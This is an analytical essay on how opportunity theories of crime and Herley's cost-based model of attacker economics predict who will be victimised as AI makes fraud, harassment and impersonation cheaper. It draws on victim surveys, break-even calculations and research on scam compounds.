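# Who is harmed as AI makes fraud, harassment and impersonation cheaper

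## How opportunity theories explain who becomes a victim of crime

Opportunity theories in criminology explain crime mainly by the circumstances in which it happens, rather than by the criminal's character. Criminologists who use them assume that some people will always be willing to steal, deceive or threaten, and study the conditions under which such people succeed: who or what was within reach, what it was worth, and whether anyone was there to stop them. In *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020) argue that this approach leaves much about offenders unexplained but is useful for practical prevention.

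Opportunity theories were developed in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with burglary and street crime in mind. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because AI reduces the money and time an offender needs to find, reach, persuade and exploit a target through fraud, harassment or impersonation. Offenders might respond by attacking the same people more often. They might also turn to people they used to leave alone, such as those who have less money or were protected by their language or obscurity. Judging which is more likely requires an account of how offenders find their victims.

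### Three conditions for a crime

The best-known opportunity theory comes from the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, who published *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* in 1979. They wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen sharply after the Second World War even though incomes were rising too. Criminologists who traced crime to poverty would have expected it to fall. Cohen and Felson proposed that prosperity had itself made crime easier, by changing what ordinary people owned and where they spent the day.

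In their routine activity theory, a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same time and place. Crime can therefore increase while the number of motivated offenders stays the same, if daily life brings offenders together with unguarded targets more often. A capable guardian is any person, firm or device whose presence makes an offence less likely to succeed. Police officers provide a small part of this protection, and a neighbour at the window or a colleague at the next desk provides it without meaning to. Felson preferred the word "target" to "victim" because the two can be in different places. A burglar wants the television, for example, and can take it because the owner is out.

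Cohen and Felson built a yearly index, covering 1947 to 1974, of the share of American households likely to have few people or no one at home. They added the number of married women with jobs to the number of households without a married couple, and divided the sum by all households. The index rose along with the official rates of homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary. Any two series that rise for a quarter of a century will correlate, even if nothing connects them, so this alone would persuade few people.

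In a second article, from 1980, Felson and Cohen pointed to a 30.6% rise in the employment rate among married women and a 118% rise in female college students as a share of the population. Both changes left homes empty by day or took people away from relatives who might have looked out for them. Burglars adjusted, and daytime break-ins at homes grew as a share of all burglaries while the share at commercial premises fell.

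Household goods also became easier to steal. Cohen and Felson found in Sears mail-order catalogues that the lightest television on sale weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Thieves took far more cars and small electronic goods than Americans' spending on them would predict, and mostly left refrigerators and washing machines, which are valuable but take two people and a van to move. As televisions got lighter, thefts of them could rise without anyone becoming more dishonest. This is the closest parallel in the original evidence to AI making fraud, harassment and impersonation easier.

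Later writers in this tradition use the acronym VIVA for four properties that determine how suitable a target is: value, inertia, visibility and access. Value is what the offender stands to gain, which can be symbolic, as when a harasser wants to see a person humiliated and takes no money. Inertia is whatever makes the target physically hard to carry off or overpower, such as weight, size or strength. Visibility is how exposed the target is to the offender's notice. Access is how easily the offender can reach the target and get away again. Value, visibility and access apply to online crime fairly easily. Inertia is harder to apply because a bank transfer weighs nothing, and the resistance that an online fraudster meets is mostly a person's disbelief.

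### What lifestyles and choices add

A year before Cohen and Felson, Michael Hindelang, Michael Gottfredson and James Garofalo published *Victims of Personal Crime* (1978). They sought to explain why the victimization rate, the share of a group that suffers harm in a given period, differs so much between young and old, men and women, and single and married people. They proposed lifestyle exposure theory, in which age, sex, income and marital status shape what people do during their working hours and evenings. Those habits affect people's risk by determining how often they come near likely offenders. For example, a single man of twenty who is out on a Saturday night meets more people who might rob him than a retired couple at home.

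Criminologists often treat the two theories as nearly the same, and in 1981 Cohen, James Kluegel and Kenneth Land merged them. Their version has five factors: a target's exposure to offenders, its physical proximity to them, its attractiveness, its guardianship, and the definitional properties of the crime, meaning the features of a particular offence that limit what the offender can do. Hindelang and his colleagues' distinctive claim is that belonging to a group affects a person's risk through their routine. If they are right, "men under thirty run a higher risk" holds only while men under thirty keep doing what they now do and offenders keep looking for victims in the same places. Last year's table of victims by age may therefore be a poor basis for forecasting the effects of a new technology.

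In the 1980s, Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed a rational choice account of how offenders decide. An offender weighs effort, risk and reward, often hastily and with poor information, and weighs them differently for each kind of crime. Cohen and Felson's theory can explain why a burglary was possible at every house in a street, and the rational choice account can then explain why the burglar picked one of them. It also gives a reason to expect offenders to choose differently when a crime takes less effort. The account underlies situational crime prevention, which means making an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding. It also raises the possibility of displacement, in which offences move to other targets, places or methods when somebody protects one of them better.

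Miró-Llinares and Moneva criticize cybercrime researchers for applying routine activity and rational choice as separate explanations, when their power comes from using them together. The criticism seems fair. Routine activity lists the conditions for a crime, but without an account of how offenders choose, it cannot explain why anything changes when only the offender's costs have changed. Rational choice provides that account, but it needs some description of the options offenders have.

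### When offender and victim never meet

Opportunity theory assumes that the offender and the target are in the same place at the same time, as a thief and a television must be for the thief to steal it. In *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, reprinted in the collection *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace*, Majid Yar (2005) asked how much of the theory still applies when they are apart.

Yar was answering Peter Grabosky, who had argued in 2001 that virtual crime was largely "old wine in new bottles" and that routine activity theory could explain it well. Yar granted that motives, targets and guardians all have online counterparts, but he doubted that they converge in space and time as the theory requires. Criminologists can work out who is near whom in the physical world because places stay put at fixed distances from each other, whereas online spaces appear and vanish and have no distance between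 them. An online population spread across the world's time zones also has no common daily schedule, unlike a street with its rush hours and quiet hours, so a theory that predicts crime from daily routines seems to lose its predictive power there. Yar concluded that the theory's core concepts transfer to a significant degree but that the whole framework cannot be applied as it stands.

Defenders of the theory replied that convergence still happens online. John Eck and Clarke suggested in 2003 that a shared network can take the place of a shared physical location. Bradford Reyns and colleagues added in 2011 that offender and victim need not be present at the same time, because the crime proceeds when the victim opens the offender's message. Also in 2011, Fernando Miró-Llinares argued that an offender's single action online can persist, so that victims encounter it at different times, long after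 the offender has moved on. On that view, convergence is more likely online than on the street. Miró-Llinares and Shane Johnson later proposed treating forums, mail inboxes and dating sites as "cyber places" that differ in how people interact, who can watch, and what people come to do.

Some evidence from one university contradicts the claim that online crime has no regular rhythm. David Maimon and colleagues found in 2013 that attacks on a large university's computer network rose during the university's business hours, and that attacks from abroad tracked the number of foreign users on the network.

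These replies save the theory but make it less useful. If every person with a telephone is within reach of every offender, reach no longer separates likely victims from unlikely ones, and the theory's predictions must rest on which cyber places people frequent, how visible they are there, and who guards them. The replies also do not remove a difference in scale between online crime and burglary. A burglar can be in only one house at a time, whereas Yar described the network as a "force multiplier" through which one person with few resources can reach thousands at once. Mass email fraud was one of his examples in 2005. Each further victim takes a burglar another night's work but takes the sender of a mass email almost no extra effort, a distinction Cohen and Felson had no occasion to make.

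### How well the theory predicts online victims

For more than fifteen years, researchers have used surveys to test whether people's online habits predict their losses. In an early study, *Routine Online Activity and Internet Fraud Targeting*, Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig (2010) surveyed 922 adults in Florida. They found that social and demographic characteristics shaped people's online routines, which in turn strongly shaped their risk of internet fraud. This was broadly consistent with the theory of Hindelang and his co-authors.

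Larger samples have given the theory less support. In *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) used data from 9,161 respondents in the Netherlands to estimate how value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship affected the chance of becoming a victim of each of six kinds of cybercrime. Visibility clearly mattered. Accessibility and personal guardianship, which covers what people know and do to protect themselves, mattered for some offences but not others. For consumer fraud, buying things online was associated with a higher risk and knowing about online fraud with a lower one. Value and technical guardianship, such as protective software, had almost no effect on any of the six.

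It is surprising that richer people were not victims more often, since a theory in which offenders look for valuable targets predicts that they would be. One explanation is that offenders seldom know who is rich, and someone sending the same message to a million addresses doesn't need to know. Fawn Ngo and Raymond Paternoster offered a similar reason in 2011 for finding no difference between men and women among phishing victims, suggesting that offenders try everyone they can. If this is right, the missing effect of value reflects how offenders worked at the time, and it could change if finding out who has money became easy.

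Later findings have been similarly uneven. *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization*, a survey across Virginia, supports the theory in general but finds that time spent online is a poor measure of exposure to offenders, and that particular activities predict particular crimes better. *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization* (Huber, Pospisil and colleagues, 2025), a representative survey in Austria, finds that victims of financial, data and personal cybercrimes differ from each other in their demographics and in how well guarded they are. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) starts from the premise that findings on the theory had been inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from grouping together offences that have different victims.

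The most recent detailed test is *Assessing the Gendered Risks of Online Fraud Victimization in a General Population Sample* (2026), which surveyed 1,203 adults in Michigan in March 2025. It asked whether, in the previous six months, they had sent money to someone who defrauded them online, through a romantic relationship or by some other means. About 9% said yes (11% of the men and 7% of the women). The study then fitted a model with all the habits, precautions and personal characteristics together, and reported odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds of having lost money rise with each step up the scale for that factor.

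| Factor, full model | Odds ratio per step |
|---|---|
| Time on dating platforms | 1.49 |
| Time on social media | 1.28 |
| Use of a gaming console | 1.18 |
| Knowing one's social media contacts | 0.73 |
| Age, per year | 0.98 |

The odds ratios multiply with each step up the scale. Someone who spends 11 to 15 hours a week on dating platforms is three steps above someone who spends none, and so has about 3.3 times the odds of becoming a victim. Being thirty years older roughly halves the odds. Telephones, laptops and tablets made no measurable difference, nor did online shopping or banking. This pattern fits the idea of cyber places fairly well, because the risk is associated with activities in which strangers strike up conversations. Income had no clear effect, as Leukfeldt and Yar would have predicted.

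When the researchers analysed men and women separately, use of gaming, social media and dating platforms predicted losses among men but not among women. Among women, the protective habit was checking the domain name of an email's sender (odds ratio 0.71). A predictor can reach statistical significance in one group and miss it in another without the groups really differing, and the analysis used more than twenty predictors although only 46 of the women had lost money. The researchers also tested the differences directly, and only the one for dating platforms was statistically significant. Each step up in dating platform use raised the odds of a loss by about 80% for men but did not change them for women.

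The respondents had signed up to take surveys online, and 9% of them reported fraud in six months, compared with 1.25% in twelve months in a 2017 national survey of financial fraud. Fraud may have grown a great deal since then, and the two surveys asked different questions, but a gap that wide suggests that the panel is unusual or that some answers are false. The survey was also conducted only once, so it is hard to tell whether people took precautions before or after a fraud. In one version of the model, people who often reviewed their list of online friends had higher odds of having lost money, most likely because they began reviewing it after the loss. In a British survey, people with unique passwords similarly reported more financial fraud.

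Following people over time avoids that problem. In one two-wave study of 1,886 people, researchers recorded how respondents actually behaved, including the strength of the passwords they chose and how they handled phishing emails, and asked a year later who had become a victim. Few habits, precautions or personal characteristics predicted who did. This may be partly because "victim" covers two separate events. For telecom and online fraud, daily routines help predict who receives an attempt but do not seem to predict who loses money. Losses are associated mainly with risky online behaviour and low self-control. Offenders have costs at both stages, first to reach people and then to persuade them.

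None of these surveys measures what the offender paid. Suppose the cost of writing to one person, in their own language and with details from their life, drops from twenty dollars to twenty cents. Nothing on Cohen and Felson's list has changed for the recipient, who has the same savings, public profile and bank as before. The theory implies that attacks will increase, but not by how much, because its terms have no common unit. It cannot show how much easier access must become to make up for a small bank balance, or how strong a guardian must be to outweigh a large one. The odds ratios do not help either, since researchers estimated them while offenders faced the old costs. To find out who has newly become worth attacking, one has to compare the offender's expected gain with the cost of the attack in the same unit.

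## How the cost of an attack decides who is worth attacking

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this comparison in a series of papers that began in 2010. He wanted to explain why only a small fraction of the internet's roughly two billion users became victims in any year, even though many neglected basic precautions. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) argues that there are too few attackers for every user to face one who tries everything until something works, as security engineers usually imagined. If every user did, almost everybody with a weak password would have lost money. Even with two million cybercriminals in the world, about a third of the number of software developers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Offenders therefore have to choose whom to attack, and Herley worked out how they would choose if they only wanted money.

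### Gain, cost and scale

His basic condition is that the expected gain from an attack must exceed its cost:

E(G) − C > 0

Here E(G) is the average gain over all of an offender's attacks, including those that fail. C is the attack cost, which is all the money and time the offender spends, including on cash-out (turning a successful deception into money the offender can keep).

C is above zero for online crime, though people often treat it as zero. Herley argued that if attacks cost nothing, offenders would attack everyone continuously, and it would be puzzling that there is so little spam. Somebody has to set up the program that finds victims and pay for the machines, and a program that finds dozens of victims one day may not find dozens more the next.

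Attacks also differ in how the total cost grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack, doubling the number adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2C(N)

Mass phishing, in which an offender sends everyone the same message imitating a bank or another trusted sender, is the usual example of a scalable attack. In a non-scalable attack, each target takes separate effort, so C(N), the cost of attacking N people, grows in proportion to N. When Herley was writing, this was true of almost any attack that required knowledge of a particular person, such as a letter that mentions the target's employer. Some frauds combine the two types. The well-known email from a supposed Nigerian official goes out to millions of people at almost no cost, but the fraudster must then spend time corresponding with everyone who replies.

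Mass and targeted attacks reach very different numbers of people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) cites a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each target, with that time valued at the minimum wage, can approach 386 people for the same sum. The spammer reaches about 900,000 people for each one the targeted attacker reaches. Personal details make a message more persuasive, but in one experiment Herley cites, they raised the success rate by a factor of 4.5, far too little to offset that difference.

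The spammer could not afford to personalize the emails either. Each one earned less than a thousandth of a cent, so even with 4.5 times as many responses, the spammer would have lost money by spending more than two or three thousandths of a cent extra per message. A personal letter costing 20 cents would have been thousands of times too expensive. Cheap personalization therefore pays only in frauds that take far more from each victim than this campaign did.

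### Why targeted attackers needed rich victims

A targeted attacker reaches fewer people than a mass attacker, so to earn as much from the same spending, they must succeed more often, take more from each victim, or both. An attacker's earnings are the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who succumb and the average amount taken from each victim. For example, an attacker who reaches 10,000 times fewer people could earn as much as the mass attacker by taking 1,000 times as much from each victim and succeeding ten times as often. Herley concluded that a higher success rate alone would almost never be enough, so targeted attackers must look for people who are worth much more than average.

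Choosing targets beats picking them at random only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can tell who they are. Wealth and fame are concentrated enough. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at 1.8%. That looks too low, but his argument depends only on most people having below-average wealth, which they do. A targeted attacker does best to ignore that majority.

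This may be another reason Leukfeldt and Yar found that wealth had almost no effect on people's risk. Targeted attackers were too few, and focused on too few people, to show up in a survey of the general population.

Florêncio and Herley gave an example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an offender who knew the name could get into an occasional bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Only the offender's costs protect these dog owners, and they would lose that protection if the names became cheap to find out.

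### Telling good targets from bad ones

A viable target is someone from whom the offender would gain more than the attack costs. Offenders cannot observe this directly, so they have to guess from signs such as a person's address, job or age, and every wrong guess costs money. Herley treated this as a classification problem, like screening for a rare disease.

Suppose that a share d of a population of N people are viable targets. The offender attacks a fraction tp of them (the true-positive rate) and a fraction fp of everyone else (the false-positive rate). That makes d × tp × N attacks on viable targets and (1 − d) × fp × N attacks on other people. Let T be the share of attacks that must succeed for the offender to break even. Dividing the successes by all the attacks and requiring the result to be at least T gives, when d and T are both small:

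tp / fp ≥ T / d

In other words, whatever sign the offender relies on must be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among other people.

If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the ratio is 500. Herley pointed out that mammograms achieve a ratio of only about 14.5, and doctors deciding whether to remove an appendix about 7.8, after decades of research on huge numbers of patients. Fraudsters have much less to learn from, because they must find victims before they can work out what victims have in common.

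If the cost of an attack falls a hundredfold and the gain from a success stays the same, the offender can afford 2,000 attempts per success instead of 20. T becomes 1/2,000 and the required ratio drops to 5, so a rule for picking victims can be less accurate than a mammogram and still be profitable.

When the required ratio falls a hundredfold, from 500 to 5, the number of people an offender can attack may grow by much more than a hundredfold. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 viable targets. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley represented what the offender knows about each person as a score that tends to be higher for viable targets. In his least accurate version, the score ranks a viable person above a non-viable one nine times out of ten. With this score, an offender who needs a ratio of 500 can attack about 26 people, one of whom is viable.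 An offender who needs a ratio of only 5 can attack about 159,000 people and reach 79 of the 100 viable targets.

Those are upper limits, at which the offender only breaks even. An offender who stopped where profit was highest would attack about 36,000 people in the cheaper case, including about 51 of the viable targets, though competition between offenders would push the numbers back up. These figures are illustrative, because d and the score's accuracy are assumed. In this example, cheaper attacks expose many more people to attempts than to losses.

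Lower costs also help offenders who have little money. Herley described an attacker whose attempts cost $20 each and succeed once in a thousand times. With $10,000, this attacker can pay for 500 attempts and has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. If each attempt cost 20 cents, the same budget would pay for 50,000 attempts, and at least one would almost certainly succeed.

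### The break-even value

So far the number of viable targets has stayed fixed, but cheaper attacks also make more people viable. To see how many, it helps to split Herley's cost into two parts. Let c be the cost of attacking one target, whether or not the attack succeeds, and k the cost of cash-out, which the offender pays only after a success. Let s be the success rate and V the amount the offender can take from a victim. The expected gain from one attack is then s × (V − k), and the attack pays if this is more than c. Setting the two equal gives the break-even value, the smallest amount an offender must be able to take from a target for the attack to pay on average:

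V* = c / s + k

The first term is the cost of all the attempts needed for one success. At a success rate of 1%, the offender pays for a hundred attempts on average. The table uses that success rate and a cash-out cost of $100. Its numbers are hypothetical.

| Cost per target (c) | Cost of attempts per success (c/s) | Cash-out cost (k) | Break-even value (V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | $100 | $2,100 |
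| $0.20 | $20 | $100 | $120 |
| $0.002 | $0.20 | $100 | $100.20 |

Cutting the cost per target from $20 to 20 cents lowers the break-even value from $2,100 to $120. Anyone from whom an offender could take an amount between those two figures becomes worth attacking. A second hundredfold cut makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining cost is cash-out. An offender cannot profit from a victim who yields less than the cash-out cost, k, however cheap the deception becomes. If cash-out cost $1,000 per success, the first cut would lower the break-even value only from $3,000 to $1,020, and people with a few hundred dollars to lose would still not be worth attacking.

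V is the amount an offender can extract from a person, which may differ a lot from that person's wealth. A student with no savings but a credit card may have a higher V than a homeowner whose money is all in the house. Herley noted that attacking the richest people in the world is not reliably profitable, even though everyone knows who they are.

The floor also depends on how offenders pay for cash-out. If an accomplice charges a fixed fee or has to be recruited each time, k works as described. If the accomplice keeps half the takings instead, there is no floor, and the break-even value in the second row falls to $40. Most real arrangements probably combine the two.

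### What it costs to keep the money

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio argued that cashing out was the main obstacle in at least one large branch of online crime, the theft of bank passwords. They started from Regulation E, a US rule that guarantees consumers get their money back when someone steals their bank password. A thief can transfer money out of the account, but the bank can reverse the transfer once it discovers the fraud. The thief therefore needs a money mule, an often unwitting accomplice who receives the transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss.

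*Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) concluded that the bottleneck was recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords. A mule can be used only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. According to Herley, this also explains reports that stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, since there were far more credentials than anyone could turn into money.

If mules are scarce, making phishing cheaper just adds to the stolen passwords that thieves cannot use. It might also raise k, because more offenders would compete for the same mules. But this evidence is more than ten years old, and it concerns money that thieves move without the owner's knowledge. Someone who believes a fraudster's story may send the money personally, by an irreversible method, and so do the mule's job. Cashing out should therefore be less of a barrier to impersonation frauds that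 end in a voluntary payment than it was to password theft.

Offences that are not about money may involve no cash-out. In 2012 hackers spent several hours taking over the journalist Mat Honan's accounts, and wiped several of his devices. Honan thought himself lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account. Herley thought they would have struggled to make money from the access they had gained, but they did not need to, because the damage was done as soon as they got in.

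Herley's model covers only financial crime, and he left open who is most at risk from other crimes. The break-even formula suggests a partial answer. For someone who wants to humiliate a former partner, V is the value the offender places on that person's distress, so a wealthier stranger would not be a better target. Lower costs should therefore lead more people to act on grudges they already have, but not to seek new targets.

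### How language models could combine breadth with depth

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case that AI will widen the range of victims. It divides attackers into those who seek depth, putting great effort into one valuable target such as a bank, and those who seek breadth, attacking millions of people in the same crude way. Until recently almost nobody could do both, because adapting an attack to each victim took human labour, so ordinary people seldom had to worry about an attack designed for them.

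In what Carlini and colleagues call a toy model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, could raise the profit per victim by working out what each person would pay for or fall for. These models make mistakes, but that matters less to criminals than to most businesses. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the criminal loses about 10% of the revenue.

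This does not make targeted attacks scalable in Herley's sense. Every tailored message or conversation still uses some computing power, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. But c, the cost per target, falls. Once c is small enough compared with what an average victim yields, the fact that an attack is non-scalable no longer protects people.

The same reasoning applies to people whom offenders overlooked because there were few others like them. Herley showed that an offender does much worse when viable targets fall into many small groups that each need a different approach. In his example, splitting the same number of viable targets into 20 groups cut the number of victims by a factor of 17. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that attackers concentrate on popular software because finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program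 with ten million, but not a thousand times less. Speakers of a small language or members of an unusual profession may have been protected from fraud in the same way, and would lose that protection if adapting an approach to them cost almost nothing.

Language models might also change the stories that fraudsters tell. In his 2012 paper, Herley asked why so many fraudsters say they are in Nigeria, a country that many people associate with scams. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. He argued that an absurd story saves the fraudster time, because anyone who answers it is probably gullible enough to pay. A more believable story would attract many people who write back for weeks and then change their minds. If software handles the correspondence, these people take up very little of the fraudster's time, so there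 is less reason to put them off. Fraudsters would then probably tell more believable stories and reach a wider range of victims.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many businesses spend little on security because they do not expect anyone to bother attacking them. In a British government survey that they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Murphy and Stone think these businesses have mostly got away with this because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. They expect AI to reduce the cost of each additional attack, let less skilled people attempt one, and make offenders harder to trace. Many businesses would then become worth attacking for the first time, with their defences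 unchanged.

Both papers are mainly about breaking into computers, and neither measures what has happened to victims. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of the attacks they tested were still too expensive to use widely at 2025 prices. Their economic reasoning is sound, but how far it has come true depends on which costs have fallen.

### Reasons to expect something else

AI could also make offenders more selective. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests that reliable AI agents might choose targets more precisely, which could reduce the scale of attacks. He is unsure how much this would improve on cruder methods, since attackers can already send something to everyone and see who responds.

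In Herley's model, better information reduces wasted attempts but increases the number of people who lose money. When an attack has very few viable targets, an offender whose score is right nine times in ten might find it most profitable to attack only 0.19% of those viable targets. If the score were right 99 times in 100, the figure would be 32%. The additional victims would be people whose susceptibility leaves a trace that offenders can find, most clearly a previous loss. Herley mentions that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a "recovery" scam, in which a fraudster offers to get the lost money back.

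When contacting one more person takes almost no time or money, an offender has no reason to leave anyone out. Offenders are therefore likely to become more selective in frauds that still need hours of a person's time, and to target more people in frauds that software can carry out from start to finish.

Offenders might instead use AI to move up to richer targets. Suppose that a shortage of money mules limits a gang to ten cash-outs a month. However little each attempt costs, the gang earns more from ten victims who lose $20,000 each than from ten who lose $200, so it would use cheap research and persuasion to go after the rich. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "target uplift" for a greater ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims.

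Researchers looked for target uplift, a shift toward larger targets, in models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, they found no clear sign of target uplift. The estimated number of attackers rose for small firms and hardly changed for large ones, and successful attacks also increased much more against small firms. The results for critical infrastructure were mixed, with attackers shifting toward large facilities but successful attacks growing less there than at small ones.

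This is weak evidence in either direction. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative, and most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The move towards large infrastructure was also most noticeable when the estimators assumed AI more capable than 2025 systems, and AI has since become much better at hacking. The estimates also do not cover individuals, whose defences do not necessarily improve with wealth as companies' defences tend to.

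Success rates might fall as attacks become more common. Herley observed that when many offenders use the same cheap method, each earns less. If everyone receives convincing personal messages every day, people may stop trusting them. In the example with a cost of 20 cents per target, a drop in the success rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the break-even value from $120 to $300. That is still far below the original $2,100, so growing suspicion would undo only a small part of the reduction.

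### Five predictions

If cheaper attacks mainly add victims who lose small amounts, total losses should rise while the median loss falls. For example, if ten people used to lose $5,000 each and cheaper attacks add 90 people who lose $500 each, the total rises from $50,000 to $95,000 and the median falls from $5,000 to $500. If offenders mostly move to richer targets instead, the median should rise.

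The model and the objections to it lead to five predictions about what happens as AI makes attacks cheaper:

1. More of the victims will be people with neither wealth nor fame, because smaller takings will cover the cost of an attack.
2. The typical loss will fall while the total rises.
3. Where information about people is cheap but each attempt still takes effort, attacks will concentrate on those who are most susceptible, and especially on people who have lost money to fraud before.
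4. Where the motive is personal, as in much harassment and sexual image abuse, most victims will be people the offender already knows.
5. Where cash-out stays costly, attacks will spread little to people with less to lose, however cheap the deception becomes.

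## Which steps of an attack AI has made cheaper

An attack on a person can involve five steps. The offender chooses a target, gathers facts about them, produces a message, voice or image, keeps up a conversation, and turns the deception into money. In the break-even formula, the first four steps make up c, the cost per target, and the last is k, the cash-out cost, which sets the formula's floor. AI's effect on the break-even point therefore depends on which steps it has made cheaper.

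### The price of AI and the price of a crime

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has fallen an estimated 13-fold or so a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, one model could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for $0.0004. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

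The cost of fraud does not fall at any of these rates, because offenders also pay for things other than AI. Suppose an attack costs $10 per target, of which $1 is spent on AI. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total to $9.08, and a second such fall saves only another seven cents. Offenders save much more when AI takes over work that a person used to do, and the amount depends on what that person cost.

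Benchmarks also consist of exam questions and games, and nobody has a comparable price series for winning a stranger's trust. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have produced fluent small talk for years, so an offender who needs only that has probably already had most of the benefit of falling prices.

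### What each step costs

The most detailed account of the work involved in fraud comes from research on romance baiting. The offender befriends or courts someone for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal gangs run much of this fraud from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with workers they have trafficked. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, and five victims. The table combines its findings with what other sources show about fraud in general.

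| Step | Cost before language models | Cost in 2026 | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Contact lists, and staff time spent screening replies | Much the same, with software to sort the replies | Weak: interviews, few prices |
| Gathering facts | Staff time, spent searching or asking the target | Little changed in long frauds; probably much lower where offenders research people in advance | Weak: few documented cases against individuals |
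| Producing the message, voice or image | A fluent writer or speaker; stolen photographs | A fraction of a cent for a short text; voices and images also cheap | Good for text; general statements for voices |
| Holding the conversation | Weeks of a worker's attention | Usually still a worker, who can handle more conversations | Fair: interviews and one small trial |
| Cash-out | A money mule for every transfer or two | A laundering network's fee, or the discount on a resold gift card | Good on volume, poor on price |

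In romance baiting, scammers choose targets and gather facts about them at the same time. Workers write to large numbers of strangers and ask those who answer about their age, work, city, family and experience of investing. Managers then drop people who have little money, reply rarely or stay doubtful, because the weeks of conversation that follow take too much work to spend on them. Herley's model predicts this selection. AI has had little to contribute here, since the targets supply the facts themselves.

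Using AI to research victims could save more effort in frauds that open with a tailored approach. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) says that AI agents can now plan and carry out whole fraud schemes, beginning with research on the victims. It cites only one example, an August 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic. The tasks INTERPOL lists include breaking into systems, picking out valuable data and calculating a ransom, which sounds like hackers extorting an organization. That is poor evidence about fraud against individuals, but it suggests that AI can do the research.

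The evidence is much better for written messages. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their style, draft replies, and translate into languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One translates between more than 100 languages, and the other manages conversations on 15 platforms and can reply automatically. A gang that once needed someone who wrote good Italian to defraud Italians can now use a short piece of AI text, which should cost no more than answering one of Epoch's exam questions. Any protection from fraud that speaking a less common language may have given people is now weaker.

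Fake pictures have also become harder to recognize. In a December 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults identified images from early versions of one popular generator 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. INTERPOL describes voice-cloning kits sold at "affordable prices" that need ten seconds of recorded speech, but gives no figures.

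Live video scams still take human labour, because software changes the caller's face but a person has to charm the target. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, describes job advertisements for people to make around a hundred video calls a day.

Some of the savings at this step have little to do with AI. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee, describes a phishing kit with hundreds of ready-made templates for fake websites. Offenders used it to put up about 200,000 fraudulent sites in 20 days. One of Gressel and colleagues' interviewees had heard that a copy of a fake investment platform cost a little over $200, and the identity documents used to open social media accounts sell for $70 to $100. Offenders can spread these costs over hundreds of targets, so the cost per person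 is very small.

### Holding the conversation

Most of the labour goes into conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on first contact and on building trust, mostly from scripts. The other 13% managed them, ran the technology, laundered the proceeds, and took over each victim when it was time to extract money. If software could do the scripted part, about 260 of the 300 jobs would disappear.

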